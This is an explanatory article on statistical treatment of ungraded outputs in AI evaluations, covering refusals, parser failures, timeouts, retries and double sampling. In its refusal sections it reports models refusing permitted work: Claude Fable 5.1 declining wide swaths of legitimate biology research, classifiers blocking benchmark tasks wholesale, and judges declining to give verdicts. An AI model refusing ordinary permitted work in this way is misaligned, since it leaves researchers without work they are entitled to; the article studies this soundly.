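Evaluation software has to record something as the score when an output has no grade, and many users will keep the default. The research group Epoch AI runs its own evaluations on Inspect, and on the multiple-choice benchmark GPQA Diamond it gives no points when a reply lacks the required "Answer:" followed by a letter. Yi-34B-Chat averaged 15% over 16 runs and open-mistral-7b got 13%, both below the 25% expected from random guessing. Epoch AI attributes these low scores to poor formatting.

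These scores give a rough idea of how many answers the parser missed. If Yi-34B-Chat did at least as well as guessing (25%) on the answers the parser could read, the parser read at most 60% of its answers, because 25% of 60% is its score of 15%. The score therefore mostly measures formatting. Epoch AI publishes the outputs and their individual scores for this test, so readers can look up what happened, which they couldn't work out from the 15% alone.

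Inspect usually scores refusals as zero, which has a similar effect. The table shows how much such choices change the score in the example. Its scores are for the model alone, so the 30 prompts that the fallback answered count as blocked.

| Treatment of outputs without a grade | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Drop all of them | 607/815 | 74.5% |
| Fill each gap with the average grade | 607/815, unchanged | 74.5% |
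| Count unparseable outputs as wrong, drop the rest | 607/845 | 71.8% |
| Also count refusals and blocks as wrong | 607/920 | 66.0% |
| Count everything without a grade as wrong | 607/1,100 | 55.2% |

If 74 of the 185 ungraded answers are correct, as assumed earlier, the model answered 681 of 1,100 prompts correctly, or 61.9%. None of the treatments gives this figure. Counting every missing grade as wrong gives too low a score because it treats those 74 correct answers as errors. Replacing missing grades with the average is no better than dropping them, and it makes the score appear to rest on 1,100 grades instead of 815.

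Software can also require users to decide how to handle missing scores. The program beam, which ranks methods by their benchmark scores, stops with an error if a method has no score on some metric, according to beam's *Missing data in benchmark scores*. The user then has to choose whether to rank each method on the metrics it does have, count the missing score as the worst possible result, or fill it in with the average. beam's documentation discourages using the average because it makes up values.

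This is a better default for anyone who publishes rankings, since the user can't overlook the decision. But it applies only when a metric is missing entirely. If a method ran on eight of ten datasets, beam averages the eight without making the user decide how to treat the other two. A method that crashed on the two hardest datasets would get an average that overstates its performance.

### Losses multiply when every score must be present

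Some analyses use an output only if a whole set of related outputs is complete. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether LLM judges change their scores when the prompt mentions an earlier score. They asked eight judges to rate each of 20 texts 100 times at every combination of three prompt versions and four sampling temperatures, for 192,000 attempted evaluations. Of these, 185,271 returned a valid numeric score and 3.5% did not.

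One statistic was calculated only from complete triplets, in which all three versions of the prompt had a valid score. Of 64,000 possible triplets, 59,136 were complete, so the loss rose to 7.6%. If 3.5% of scores went missing independently, about 10% of triplets would be incomplete. The actual loss was smaller because missing scores tended to occur in the same triplets. With ten scores per set instead of three, independent losses of 3.5% would leave 30% of sets incomplete.

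The loss also varied widely by model. GPT-4.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost almost no triplets, while Llama-3.1-8B lost 15.0% and Llama-3.2-3B lost 27.4%. The overall loss rate of 7.6% is a poor estimate for either group, which is a good reason to report response rates for each model.

Kapetanovic and colleagues limited the effect of the triplet rule by using all valid scores for their main results. They used the triplets only for Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the scores. The rule seems unnecessary even there, because *d* compares only two of the three prompt versions and its formula does not require matched scores. The rule discarded 7,863 valid scores, more than the 6,729 that were already missing.

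### Checking whether the treatment matters

An evaluator who has recorded the codes can repeat the analysis under several treatments. *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, reports 48 such analyses. It computed each result it checked in eight versions, one for every combination of three binary choices: whether to remove a duplicated item, whether to average by item or pool all the responses, and whether to exclude items with fewer than five valid runs. The main outcome was Kendall's *W*, which measures agreement among rankings from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). When *GYROval* compared model rankings across the four roles a model could play, *W* on one of the two value scales ranged only from 0.716 to 0.741 across the eight versions.

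*GYROval*'s other check filled the gaps with each item's most common response, which moved *W* by at most 0.0051. This is reassuring, but the check left many gaps unfilled. In English, 2,658 of 148,500 responses were unusable, of which only 51 were explicit refusals. The procedure filled 1,518. The remaining 1,140 equals the number of responses in the 38 cases where a model gave no usable answer in any of its 30 runs on an item. Those cases were presumably left unfilled because there was no common response to copy.

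The procedure left about 43% of the missing outputs unfilled, all of them from four models. Researchers should report how many missing outputs a sensitivity check changed, since a stable result means less if the check skipped the cases with no data at all.

### What a published result should include

AAPOR asks researchers to prepare a table of final codes for all cases and make it available on request. An AI evaluator can publish such a table with the score, because the log already contains the necessary data. If the evaluation covers several models, the table needs a column for each. The raw outputs and stop reasons are also worth keeping so that someone with a better parser can recode the outputs later.

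| What to report | In the example |
|---|---|
| What the score describes | Share of the model's own complete answers that are correct |
| Prompts sent and attempts scored | 1,100 prompts, first attempt only |
| Final codes | Counts for all eleven codes, A1 to C4 |
| What counts as complete | A correctness grade and a clarity score |
| Response rates, by name | RR1 68.2%, RR2 74.1% |
| Answers from a fallback | 30 (2.7% of prompts), not in the score |
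| Correctness grades by prompt type | Routine 665 of 700, science 150 of 300 |
| Main score and treatment of gaps | 74.5%, all ungraded outputs dropped |
| Scores under other treatments | 71.8% with unparseable outputs wrong, 55.2% with every gap wrong |
| Settings that affect the codes | Token limit, parser version, fallback setting, judge model |

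## Finding out how ungraded outputs differ from graded ones

A complete log shows how many outputs went ungraded and at which stage, but the bias identity also includes the gap in score between graded and ungraded outputs. Nobody can observe that gap directly, but an evaluator can check whether the two groups differ on auxiliary variables, which are features known for every output, such as topic or prompt format.

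### Why the response rate is a poor guide

The 59 survey studies that the National Research Council cites come from a meta-analysis by Groves and Peytcheva (2008), *The Impact of Nonresponse Rates on Nonresponse Bias*. The researchers in each study had some way of learning about nonrespondents. Some matched their sample to administrative records, or drew it from a list that already had information about everyone on it. Others used answers from a short screening interview, went back to the nonrespondents later, or asked people whether they would take part in a future survey. Comparing respondents with the full sample gave 959 estimates of bias, or about 16 per study.

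The nonresponse rate predicted bias poorly partly because much of the variation in bias was between statistics from the same survey, which had the same or nearly the same nonresponse rate. A survey can therefore estimate one quantity well and another badly, depending on whether each is related to people's reasons for not responding.

These were surveys of people, so the biases may differ in size in AI evaluation, but the same reasoning applies. In the running example, the 815 graded outputs might give a nearly unbiased estimate of the system's politeness but a badly biased estimate of its accuracy. An evaluator who publishes both scores has to check each one for bias separately.

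### Comparing the two groups

The first step is to list every feature recorded for all outputs, which usually includes the topic, the prompt format, the model's settings and the software it ran in. A feature biases the score only if it is related to both an output's chance of being graded and its grade. If graders were off sick on a Tuesday and the prompts ran in random order, Tuesday's outputs would go ungraded, but the average grade would still be unbiased.

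In the running example, the recorded feature is prompt type.

| Prompt type | Share of graded outputs | Share of ungraded outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 81.6% (665 of 815) | 18.9% (35 of 185) |
| Science | 18.4% (150 of 815) | 81.1% (150 of 185) |

Science answers make up less than a fifth of the graded outputs and more than four fifths of the ungraded ones. The graded science answers were right less often than the graded routine answers (50% compared with 80%). The complete-case mean is therefore too high, unless the ungraded answers are much better than graded answers of the same type.

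Repeating the comparison for each outcome code is worthwhile because two kinds of loss can offset each other. If a filter blocks hard biology questions and human graders skip easy but very long answers, the ungraded outputs as a whole may look about as difficult as the graded ones. The evaluator would then miss both problems and have no warning that a change to the filter would upset this balance.

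Refusals are harder to compare because there is no answer to measure. The evaluator has only the prompt and other models' results on it, though those results can be very informative. In Agents' Last Exam, for example, Claude Fable 5 ran into its safeguards on about 35% of the tasks. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, it passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The lower pass rate probably reflects the weaker fallback model rather than harder tasks. GPT-5.5 apparently passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% of all tasks, so it did at least as well on the diverted ones.

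That conclusion is tentative because the published figures aren't quite consistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, Fable 5's combined pass rate should be about 21.0%, but the article gives 22.0%. Some of the percentages may cover different sets of tasks.

### Response propensities and the R-indicator

Comparing graded and ungraded outputs one feature at a time becomes unwieldy when there are more than a few features. The usual next step is to fit a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts from all the features whether an output has a grade. The fitted probability is the output's estimated response propensity. When prompt type is the only feature, the estimate is the share of each type that was graded, 0.95 for routine outputs and 0.50 for science outputs, so no regression is necessary.

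Refusals and missing labels are better modeled separately, because what triggers a safety filter differs from what leads a tired annotator to skip an output. A single model would mix the two sets of causes.

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem (2009), in *Indicators for the Representativeness of Survey Response*, proposed summarising the spread of the propensities in one number, the R-indicator:

*R* = 1 − 2*S*

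Here *S* is the standard deviation of the propensities over all outputs, graded or not. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so *S* can't exceed 0.5 and *R* runs from 0 to 1. *R* equals 1 when every output had the same chance of being graded.

In the running example, the mean propensity is 0.815. Routine outputs are 0.135 above it and science outputs are 0.315 below it, so

*S*² = 0.7 × 0.135² + 0.3 × 0.315² = 0.0425

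which gives *S* = 0.206 and *R* = 0.59. If the evaluator had instead picked 815 of the 1,000 outputs at random for grading, the response rate would be the same and *R* would be 1.

Schouten, Cobben and Bethlehem also connect *R* to bias. If the propensities are right, the bias of the complete-case mean can't exceed *S* times the standard deviation of the scores, divided by the mean propensity. Scores of 0 or 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the limit here is 0.206 × 0.5 / 0.815, or 12.7 percentage points. The actual bias caused by the shortage of science answers is 3.5 points.

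The condition that the propensities are right is important. If wrong science answers are less likely to be graded than right ones, that adds 2.9 points of bias. The propensities above don't account for this, and *R* would be 0.59 with or without this bias.

*R* also depends heavily on which features go into the model. In the first of Kashif and colleagues' two prompt sets, three AI systems gave 360 responses about Americans and North Koreans. Removing the refusals left 160 of 180 responses about Americans and 137 of 180 about North Koreans. If nationality is the only feature, *R* is 0.87, which looks fairly good. But all 63 refusals came from Llama 3.1, and *R* drops to 0.46 when the model also includes which system answered.

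A high *R* may therefore mean only that the evaluator left out the feature that mattered. A low *R* can mislead too, because a regression with many features and few outputs will find some differences by chance. Comparing the *R* of two evaluations makes sense only if both use the same features and have similar numbers of outputs.

### Which prompts get refused

LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological research, tested Claude Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks the day Anthropic released the model. Over 10,552 runs, the model refused tasks across a wide range of biology, including every long-horizon task and nearly every task on the therapeutics and biosecurity benchmarks. On one benchmark, TxBench-PP, it answered 7 of 100 tasks.

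Seven answers are too few for a useful score even without selection. If four were right, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 18% to 90%. LatchBio said it was difficult to make a quantitative comparison with Claude Opus 5 because the samples were smaller and the problems attempted differed in difficulty. It described individual tasks instead, which seems the right choice.

Refusals depended strongly on topic. Fable 5.1 almost always refused tasks about pathogens, such as antimicrobial resistance or how viruses escape immunity. It also refused work with less obvious risks, such as assessing how a person's genetic variants affect their response to drugs. It never refused tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and it seldom refused to write data-processing code. The graded outputs therefore contain too much mouse biology and coding, and too little human genetics. The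 average score could still be useful to a mouse geneticist, but it mostly reflects work that a clinical geneticist doesn't do.

Refusal rates depended on the harness as well as topic. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands, and LatchBio tested two, Pi and Claude Code. On the SpatialBench-Verified benchmark, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time in Pi and 16.8% in Claude Code. Opus 5 had shown the opposite pattern, refusing more often in Claude Code on every benchmark outside biosecurity. An evaluator can't assume that one harness is generally stricter, so the log needs a column for the harness.

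Most refusals on the biosecurity benchmarks came almost instantly, which suggests that a classifier blocked the prompt itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work. Among these later refusals, the median run had already produced about 1,900 tokens of output and executed four commands, and 40% had opened a .h5ad file, a format common in single-cell biology.

These interrupted runs give the evaluator more to compare, because the log contains the files opened and commands executed before the block. If opening the raw data makes a block more likely, a careful run is more likely to go ungraded than one in which the model guesses without looking at the data. Careful runs probably also score better, so selection could make the model look worse than it is. LatchBio didn't test this, but an evaluator with the logs could start by comparing the early commands of blocked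 and completed runs.

Errors in detecting refusals can also differ between groups. Kashif and colleagues' filter missed curly apostrophes, which made the treatment of the two groups look more equal, but on their other prompt set the error went the opposite way. The filter flagged 67 responses there, and a hand check found that four were real answers containing a refusal phrase. All four were about North Koreans, and counting them as refusals would have raised the refusal ratio from 2.15 to 2.25. A hand check should therefore sample both flagged and unflagged responses from every group being compared.

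Some responses fall between an answer and a refusal. In the same set, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans opened with a disclaimer about being an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. Kashif and colleagues recommend recording such responses as a third category, because a yes-or-no code would mix two patterns that affect different groups.

Including the refusals in the scoring reduced the disparity that two of the LLM judges measured, as it had for Bias-Lexicon. The Llama judge had flagged responses about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as those about Americans, and this ratio fell to 2.03 with refusals included. The Mistral judge's ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78. Only the ratio for HurtLex, a list of offensive words, rose. The rise was accidental, because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list.

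Each tool examines one response at a time, but the unequal treatment shows up only when you compare refusal rates across groups. The cause of a difference still needs interpretation. Kashif and colleagues point out, for example, that North Korean prompts may trigger refusals related to sanctions.

### Which answers the software cannot read

Unparseable outputs are easier to study than refusals because the text exists and someone can read it. For example, in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks, told each model to end with "Final answer:", and extracted the answers with text patterns. They then compared the scores with an LLM judge's verdicts. The judge had agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 checks.

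The patterns failed most often on mathematics problems with free-form answers, where they could not read more than 60% of Llama-3 70B's answers and about 20% of Qwen-3 32B's. On multiple-choice questions, many mid-sized and large models had almost no failures. The unreadable answers lowered Llama-3 70B's mathematics score by 29.0 points and account for most of its fall of about 13 places in the ranking. The much smaller Llama-3 8B lost 0.8 points this way, so ranking the two models by these scores would largely compare how they write their last line.

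Grading programs can also make errors after extracting an answer. Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places on multiple-choice questions, but parsing accounted for only 0.5 of the 23.8 points it lost. In nearly all the other cases, the program found an answer but wrongly marked it as different from the reference. Those outputs have a grade, so they count as complete in the response rate, and comparing graded with ungraded outputs will not reveal the errors.

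Larger models tend to follow formatting instructions better, but the exceptions are big enough that model size can't replace a direct check. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), where copies of one model debate a question, the parser failed on 864 of 14,400 answers (6.0%) from Gemma-4-31B and on 576 of 14,320 (4.0%) from the far smaller Qwen3.5-4B. Counting unreadable answers from the newly added models as changes of mind, the assumption least favorable to the main finding, only lowered the headline correlation from 0.860 to 0.843.

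Model size may matter more for the kind of failure. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) tested models on turning clinical notes into structured data. The parsing program could extract no structure from 2.4% of the failed outputs of 14-billion-parameter models, compared with 21.0% for 8-billion-parameter models. Most of these outputs repeated endlessly, so a better parser would not have helped.

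Prompt format can affect the number of malformed answers more than the choice of model does. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) gave bar exam questions to Llama 2 and Llama 3 in many combinations of prompt and answer format. Llama 3 averaged 30.5 malformed answers per combination, but its median was 6 and its range was 0 to 100, so a few formats evidently caused most of the malformed answers. An evaluator who finds this pattern can fix the format and may not need any statistical correction.

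Checking the parser by hand helps show how ungraded outputs differ from graded ones, though the reported results need careful reading. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports that 1.3% of 500 hand-checked responses were unreadable. Of the unreadable responses, 47% gave contradictory answers, 31% buried the answer in very long text, and 22% were mostly repetition. But 1.3% of 500 is six or seven responses, too few to produce those percentages, so the breakdown must come from a larger set. The analysis left unreadable responses out of the accuracy figures on the grounds that the model was at fault, not the parser. That seems backwards if the score is supposed to describe what users get, because a model that contradicts itself has failed to answer.

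Some evaluators now use a language model to extract answers. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 such extractions and found one clear error, in a response that changed its answer halfway through. This method looks much better than the text patterns above. But GPT-4o did the first check, and a person reviewed only the five cases it flagged and ten others, so the other 85 could contain errors that GPT-4o missed.

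### Answers cut off by a limit

A token limit can make an answer unreadable by cutting it off too early. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) found that most extraction failures came from a missing final answer and few from trouble reading the mathematics. Most models had almost no unreadable outputs at any length of reasoning. The exception was Tülu-3-8B-RLVR, which often gave unreadable answers to the harder MathArena problems at the shorter lengths (128 to 512 tokens).

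Hard problems usually need longer reasoning, so a limit on output length is likely to remove more of them than easy ones and raise the complete-case mean. Checking this requires only each output's stop reason and the difficulty of its prompt. If the cut-off answers are concentrated among problems that other models also get wrong, dropping them inflates the model's score.

Agents, which work through a task over many steps, more often hit a time limit. These timeouts can come from the harness or the model. Anthropic switched harnesses for Terminal-Bench 2.1 because the old one produced 2.7 times as many timeouts at the same effort setting. The extra timeouts came from how the old harness waited for commands to finish, which is unrelated to how well the model solves problems. Endor Labs, a security company with its own coding benchmark, reported that Fable 5's long thinking caused more timeouts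 than it had seen with any earlier combination of model and harness.

Timed-out runs can succeed more often for one model than for another. Snorkel AI compared a Claude Fable and a Claude Opus model and found that the Opus model timed out more often, but most of its timed-out runs still earned full marks because the finished work survived. The Fable model tended to lose work that was close to right. Dropping every timed-out run as "incomplete" would remove mostly successes for the Opus model and mostly failures for the Fable model, biasing their scores in opposite directions.

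### Why thousands of user ratings can be worth very little

Developers with a popular product may have far more user ratings than any evaluator could afford to buy. The low share of conversations with a rating can seem unimportant when the total is large. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng explained why it isn't in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). He rewrote the error of a sample mean as a product of three factors:

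*G* − *T* = *r* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

This equation is another form of the bias identity. *G* and *T* are the graded and true means, as before, and *f* is the share of outputs with a grade. *σ* is the standard deviation of the scores over all outputs, and *r* is the correlation between whether an output has a grade (1 if it does, 0 if not) and its score.

The number of grades affects the error only through the share *f*. If a service doubles its traffic and the same kinds of users keep leaving ratings at the same rates, the number of ratings doubles but the error stays the same. The reported margin of error still shrinks, because the usual formula for it assumes random sampling.

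In the earlier chatbot example, where ratings put satisfaction at 64.3% instead of 90%, a million conversations would give 28,000 ratings. The usual 95% margin of error would be about 0.6 points, although the estimate is 25.7 points too low. An estimate from two randomly chosen users would typically be off by 21 points, which is less than the error from the 28,000 ratings. The correlation *r* that produces this error is only about −0.15.

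Much smaller correlations substantially reduce accuracy when the sample is a small share of the population. Meng estimated from polls before the 2016 US presidential election that *r* for Trump voters was about −0.005. At that value, a sample of 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, is about as accurate as a simple random sample of 400.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey that recruited people through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week in the United States. In May 2021, it overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points. At its worst, it was no more accurate than a random sample of ten people. A panel run by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 responses a week, came much closer to the official figures.

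The running example is less affected because most of its outputs have a grade. If 74 of the 185 ungraded answers are correct, *r* is 0.29, the square-root factor is 0.48 and *σ* is 0.47. Their product is the same 6.4 points as before. The evaluator graded 815 outputs, but a random sample of about 50 would have a typical error of the same size.

Nobody can calculate *r* from the ratings alone, because it depends on the unrated conversations. But a developer can compare rated and unrated conversations by topic, length, and signs of trouble, such as a user repeating a question. If rated conversations contain far more repeated questions, unhappy users are probably overrepresented. The comparison won't detect users who believed a confident wrong answer, because nothing in their conversations shows that anything went wrong.

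### Judges that decline to judge

LLM judges can also leave outputs ungraded. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) asked models whether people who had a chance to help others were good or bad. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 2 13B both gave many unreadable verdicts, Claude because it was reluctant on ethical grounds to judge someone, and Llama 2 because it often wrote long explanations that contained both "good" and "bad". A stricter format might recover many of the Llama verdicts but would probably do little for Claude's. Both problems appear as the same blank in the score file, so an evaluator has to read some of the replies to tell them apart.

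Reluctance can also vary with the material being judged. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, Pate, He and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the prompts from four psychology experiments about political opinions. The models had to rate their support for a policy and, in two of the experiments, the strength of arguments for and against it. Pate and colleagues say the information in a prompt may affect whether a model answers at all, and they warn that uneven opting out could distort LLM judging.

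Pate and colleagues dropped a model from an experiment's analysis if it gave 10% or less of the expected responses in any condition. This removed 18 of the 40 model-experiment combinations. Claude 4.5 Haiku was excluded from all four experiments, and only three models remained in all of them. The rule keeps out averages based on a small fraction of the expected responses, but the conclusions then apply only to models that will give political opinions. The researchers partly make up for this by testing which prompt features led to nonresponse.

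### Refusal rates in tests and in real use

Even a good comparison of graded and ungraded outputs applies only to the prompts tested. Reported rates for Fable 5 show how much the choice of prompts matters.

| Setting | Share blocked or passed to a fallback | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| Real use, early data from Anthropic | Under 5% | Session |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | About 8% | Task |
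| Humanity's Last Exam, run by Artificial Analysis | 9% | Task |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, run by Anthropic | 20.9% | Trial |
| Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | Task |
| ProgramBench | 100% | Task |
| Endor Labs' secure-coding benchmark | 0% | Task |

The ProgramBench figure comes from a chart in *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic's system card is consistent with it but less specific. ProgramBench's 200 tasks each require the model to rebuild a program from its compiled form. Anthropic says this core task falls within a category that its cyber classifiers block, and it published no separate score for Fable 5. Endor Labs' benchmark also has 200 tasks, all relevant to security, and Fable 5 attempted every one. The label "cybersecurity" is evidently too broad to predict a refusal, so the log needs separate categories for rebuilding compiled programs and writing safe code.

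The first row of the table counts by session, which inflates its rate relative to the other rows. If a session contains ten requests and each has an independent 0.5% chance of being blocked, about 5% of sessions will include a block. The rate per request in real use could therefore be many times lower than the 8% that Artificial Analysis recorded per task, although some of its tasks also involve many requests. Blocks probably cluster within sessions, which would reduce the inflation.

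An average over all users also doesn't show who gets blocked. Anthropic set Fable 5 to pass most biology and chemistry requests to its fallback, so a chemist might trigger the safeguards in nearly every session and a novelist in none. The chemist can't rely on the figure of under 5%, nor the novelist on the benchmark rates. Both need the refusal rate by topic, measured in real use if the developer will release that data.

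Any such rate should be reported with its date, because safeguards and fallback models change. Anthropic later replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology requests, according to its account of improving the biology safeguards. When Vals AI ran Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in September 2026, a fallback helped with 23 of 267 tasks, or 8.6%, compared with the 20.9% of trials that Anthropic had reported for Fable 5 in June. The newer safeguards may be more precise, but the two runs had different evaluators and possibly different harnesses. LatchBio found that the harness alone can triple the refusal rate.

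## Following up ungraded outputs to obtain their grades

Comparing recorded features gives only indirect evidence of how ungraded outputs would have scored. If the output exists, the evaluator can grade it later. All 185 ungraded outputs in the running example are stored answers, so the evaluator can still grade any of them with extra work. A refusal leaves no answer to grade, and asking the model again causes other problems.

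### Regrading, from cheap to expensive

The easiest follow-up is to run a better extraction program over the stored text. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) illustrates how much a better program can change scores. The company's leaderboard of open models included 1,324 hard math problems and required models to end each answer with a prescribed sentence. The old grading program often marked correct answers wrong if they used another format. Hugging Face replaced the program and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. The average math score rose by 4.66 points, but the scores of Qwen models more than doubled and those of DeepSeek models almost tripled.

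An evaluator has to apply a repair to every model. Hugging Face first noticed the problem in the Qwen models, but if it had repaired only their scores, the DeepSeek models would have received little more than a third of the credit they deserved. Failure rates can differ widely even within a model family. The text patterns that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues tested failed on 98.7% of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to one set of easy science questions, but on 0.0% of the answers from the next larger model.

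The new program should also process outputs that already have a grade. The old program may have accepted some wrong answers, and an evaluator who runs the new program only on the failures will never find those errors, so the score can only rise. New programs make mistakes too, and the extractor in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, for example, had a false positive rate of 0.9%.

Someone should then read a sample of the outputs from which the new program can't extract an answer. After improving its extractor for Korean, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) checked ten remaining failures for each model, 160 in all, and reports that none contained a valid final answer. This is good evidence about the models as a group but weaker for any one of them. If none of ten randomly chosen failures contains an answer, up to about a quarter of that model's failures could still contain one.

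A second LLM judge costs more but can handle answers that a program can't parse or that the first judge failed to grade. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) first used an LLM judge to extract the answers, then a pattern-matching program to fill the gaps. It applied this procedure to all seven systems and scored 101,977 of 102,048 responses. The 71 excluded responses could change the overall average by less than 0.1 points, whatever their scores.

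The second judge may be more lenient than the first. Suppose it passes 50% of the answers the first judge could not grade. To check for leniency, the evaluator can also give the second judge 100 answers that the first has already graded. If the first judge passed 70 of these and the second passes 78, some of the 50% probably reflects leniency. Without this check, a model whose answers the first judge often cannot grade would be graded more leniently than other models.

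Human grading costs the most, but it is usually the only option left for answers that two judges couldn't settle. The graders shouldn't know which model wrote an answer, or they may favor one model over another.

As with the rule for refusals, the evaluator should decide before seeing any new grades which outcome codes qualify, which tools to use in which order, and when to stop trying new parsers. The evaluator should also update the item-level files along with the score. After an earlier parser fix on the Hugging Face leaderboard, MaziyarPanahi pointed out in *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset* that one model's displayed score of 0.31 was much higher than the score in its detailed results. A staff member replied that the details might not have been updated with the scores.

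### Asking the model again

Unlike regrading, asking the model again produces a different output, which may be better or worse. If the evaluator asks again only when the first attempt failed, the score goes up.

Suppose two models are each given 100 prompts. Both get 60 right on the first attempt, but Model A gets the other 40 wrong, while Model B gets 20 wrong and returns nothing usable for 20. The evaluator retries those 20 prompts once, and Model B does as well on the retries as it did on the first attempt.

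| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on first attempt | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong on first attempt | 40 | 20 |
| No usable answer on first attempt | 0 | 20 |
| Correct among the retries | 0 | 12 |
| Score after retries | 60% | 72% |

Model B is now 12 points ahead, although someone who asks once is equally likely to get a correct answer from either model. The lead comes from retrying Model B's blank outputs. None of Model A's failures were blank, so none were retried. With unlimited retries, Model B would reach 75%, its accuracy when it answers. Retrying blanks therefore changes the estimand from how often a user gets a correct answer to how often the model is right when it answers.

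Retries help less when the same tasks keep failing. *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) estimated an upper bound on how often an agent picks a suitable tool. One plain retry raised the bound from 0.50 to 0.57 in one test and from 0.55 to 0.61 in another. If attempts had been independent, a success rate of 0.50 would have risen to 0.75. The paper doesn't allow retries for irreversible actions such as leaking a password, and safety evaluations shouldn't either, because a second attempt can't undo the first.

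Benchmarks differ in what they rerun. *HippoCamp* (2026), which tests agents on personal computers, reruns a task after an unparseable or empty answer, a tool failure or a timeout, but not after a wrong answer. This policy put Model B ahead, though rerunning makes sense when a broken tool prevented the agent from opening a file. *PAST-Bench* (2026) scores timed-out and crashed episodes as zero instead of rerunning them, which removes that advantage but can penalize an agent for a fault in the evaluator's equipment. *PAST-Bench* also keeps each agent's own limits, so one agent times out after 1,200 seconds and the others after 300. This is fair if the score is meant to describe the agents as their developers built them, but not if it is meant to compare their skill under equal conditions.

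*Async-RBench* (2026) has a stricter rule that suits most evaluations. It reruns an attempt only if a documented infrastructure fault made the attempt impossible to score, and the rerun uses the same task, model and settings. Attempts that produce a wrong result or exhaust their budget are scored without a rerun. Each planned run contributes one valid score, not the best of several.

Even this rule can favor some outputs. If a server fails at random once every 100 minutes on average, an hour-long run has about a 45% chance of being interrupted, compared with 5% for a five-minute run. Rerunning until something finishes would tend to replace long attempts with short ones. UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, a documentation page for the Inspect software, warns of a similar effect when an agent has a bug that only certain inputs trigger, because those inputs get "re-rolled" more often. It advises checking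 whether retried samples score differently from the rest. A difference could also mean that the retried prompts were easier or harder, so a better check is to also rerun some prompts that didn't fail.

Software can also rerun the model without the evaluator intending it. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, if a grader's API request fails and the error propagates, Inspect's retry setting can rerun the whole sample, which generates a new answer. Marking the answer "unscored" avoids this and lets the evaluator grade the stored answer later. Inspect then keeps the old scores beside the new ones by default, according to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*. A guide from LangChain, which makes software for building AI applications, recommends using a setting that leaves failed runs out of the log, then retrying those examples and adding the results to the same experiment. Evaluators who do this need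 a separate record of the first failures, because the final table won't show them.

Retrying refused prompts can also hide refusals. A model that refuses a prompt half the time will refuse it three times in a row only one time in eight. An evaluator who needs several attempts should run every prompt the same number of times and average all the results. A model altered so that it no longer refuses is a different system, so its answers can't be used to supply the original model's missing grades.

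### Double sampling

Hand grading all 185 answers may cost too much, but grading a random sample of them is enough for an unbiased estimate. Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this method for surveys in 1946, building on earlier work by Neyman. They began with a cheap mail survey, then sent interviewers to a random subsample of the people who hadn't replied. Survey researchers call the method double sampling, or two-phase sampling.

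In the running example, suppose the evaluator skips the cheaper steps, draws 60 of the 185 ungraded answers at random, and has an expert grade them all. The expert finds 24 correct, or 40%. Each of the 60 stands for about three ungraded answers, so the estimate is

(607 + 185 × 0.40) / 1,000 = 68.1%

Adding the 60 grades to the original 815 without weighting them would give 631/875, or 72.1%, which is still too high because initially ungraded answers would make up only 7% of the total instead of 18.5%. The 60 answers also have to be drawn at random, because the selection bias comes back if the expert picks the ones that look easiest to grade.

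In the notation of the bias identity, the estimate replaces the unknown mean *U* with the follow-up mean *u*:

Estimate = (1 − *m*/*n*) × *G* + (*m*/*n*) × *u*

Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017), in *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, give a formula for the variance. With *k* as the number of follow-up grades, and *s*²<sub>G</sub> and *s*²<sub>u</sub> as the variances of the original and follow-up grades, it is

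Variance = (1 − *m*/*n*) × *s*²<sub>G</sub>/*n* + (*m*/*n*)² × *s*²<sub>u</sub>/*k* + (*m*/*n*)(1 − *m*/*n*)(*G* − *u*)²/*n*

The first term comes from variation among the graded outputs and the second from the small size of the follow-up. The third arises because another batch of prompts would leave a slightly different share ungraded. In the example, the three terms are 0.000155, 0.000137 and 0.000018, which add up to 0.000310. The square root of this sum is the standard error, about 1.8 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 72%, which excludes the complete-case mean of 74.5%.

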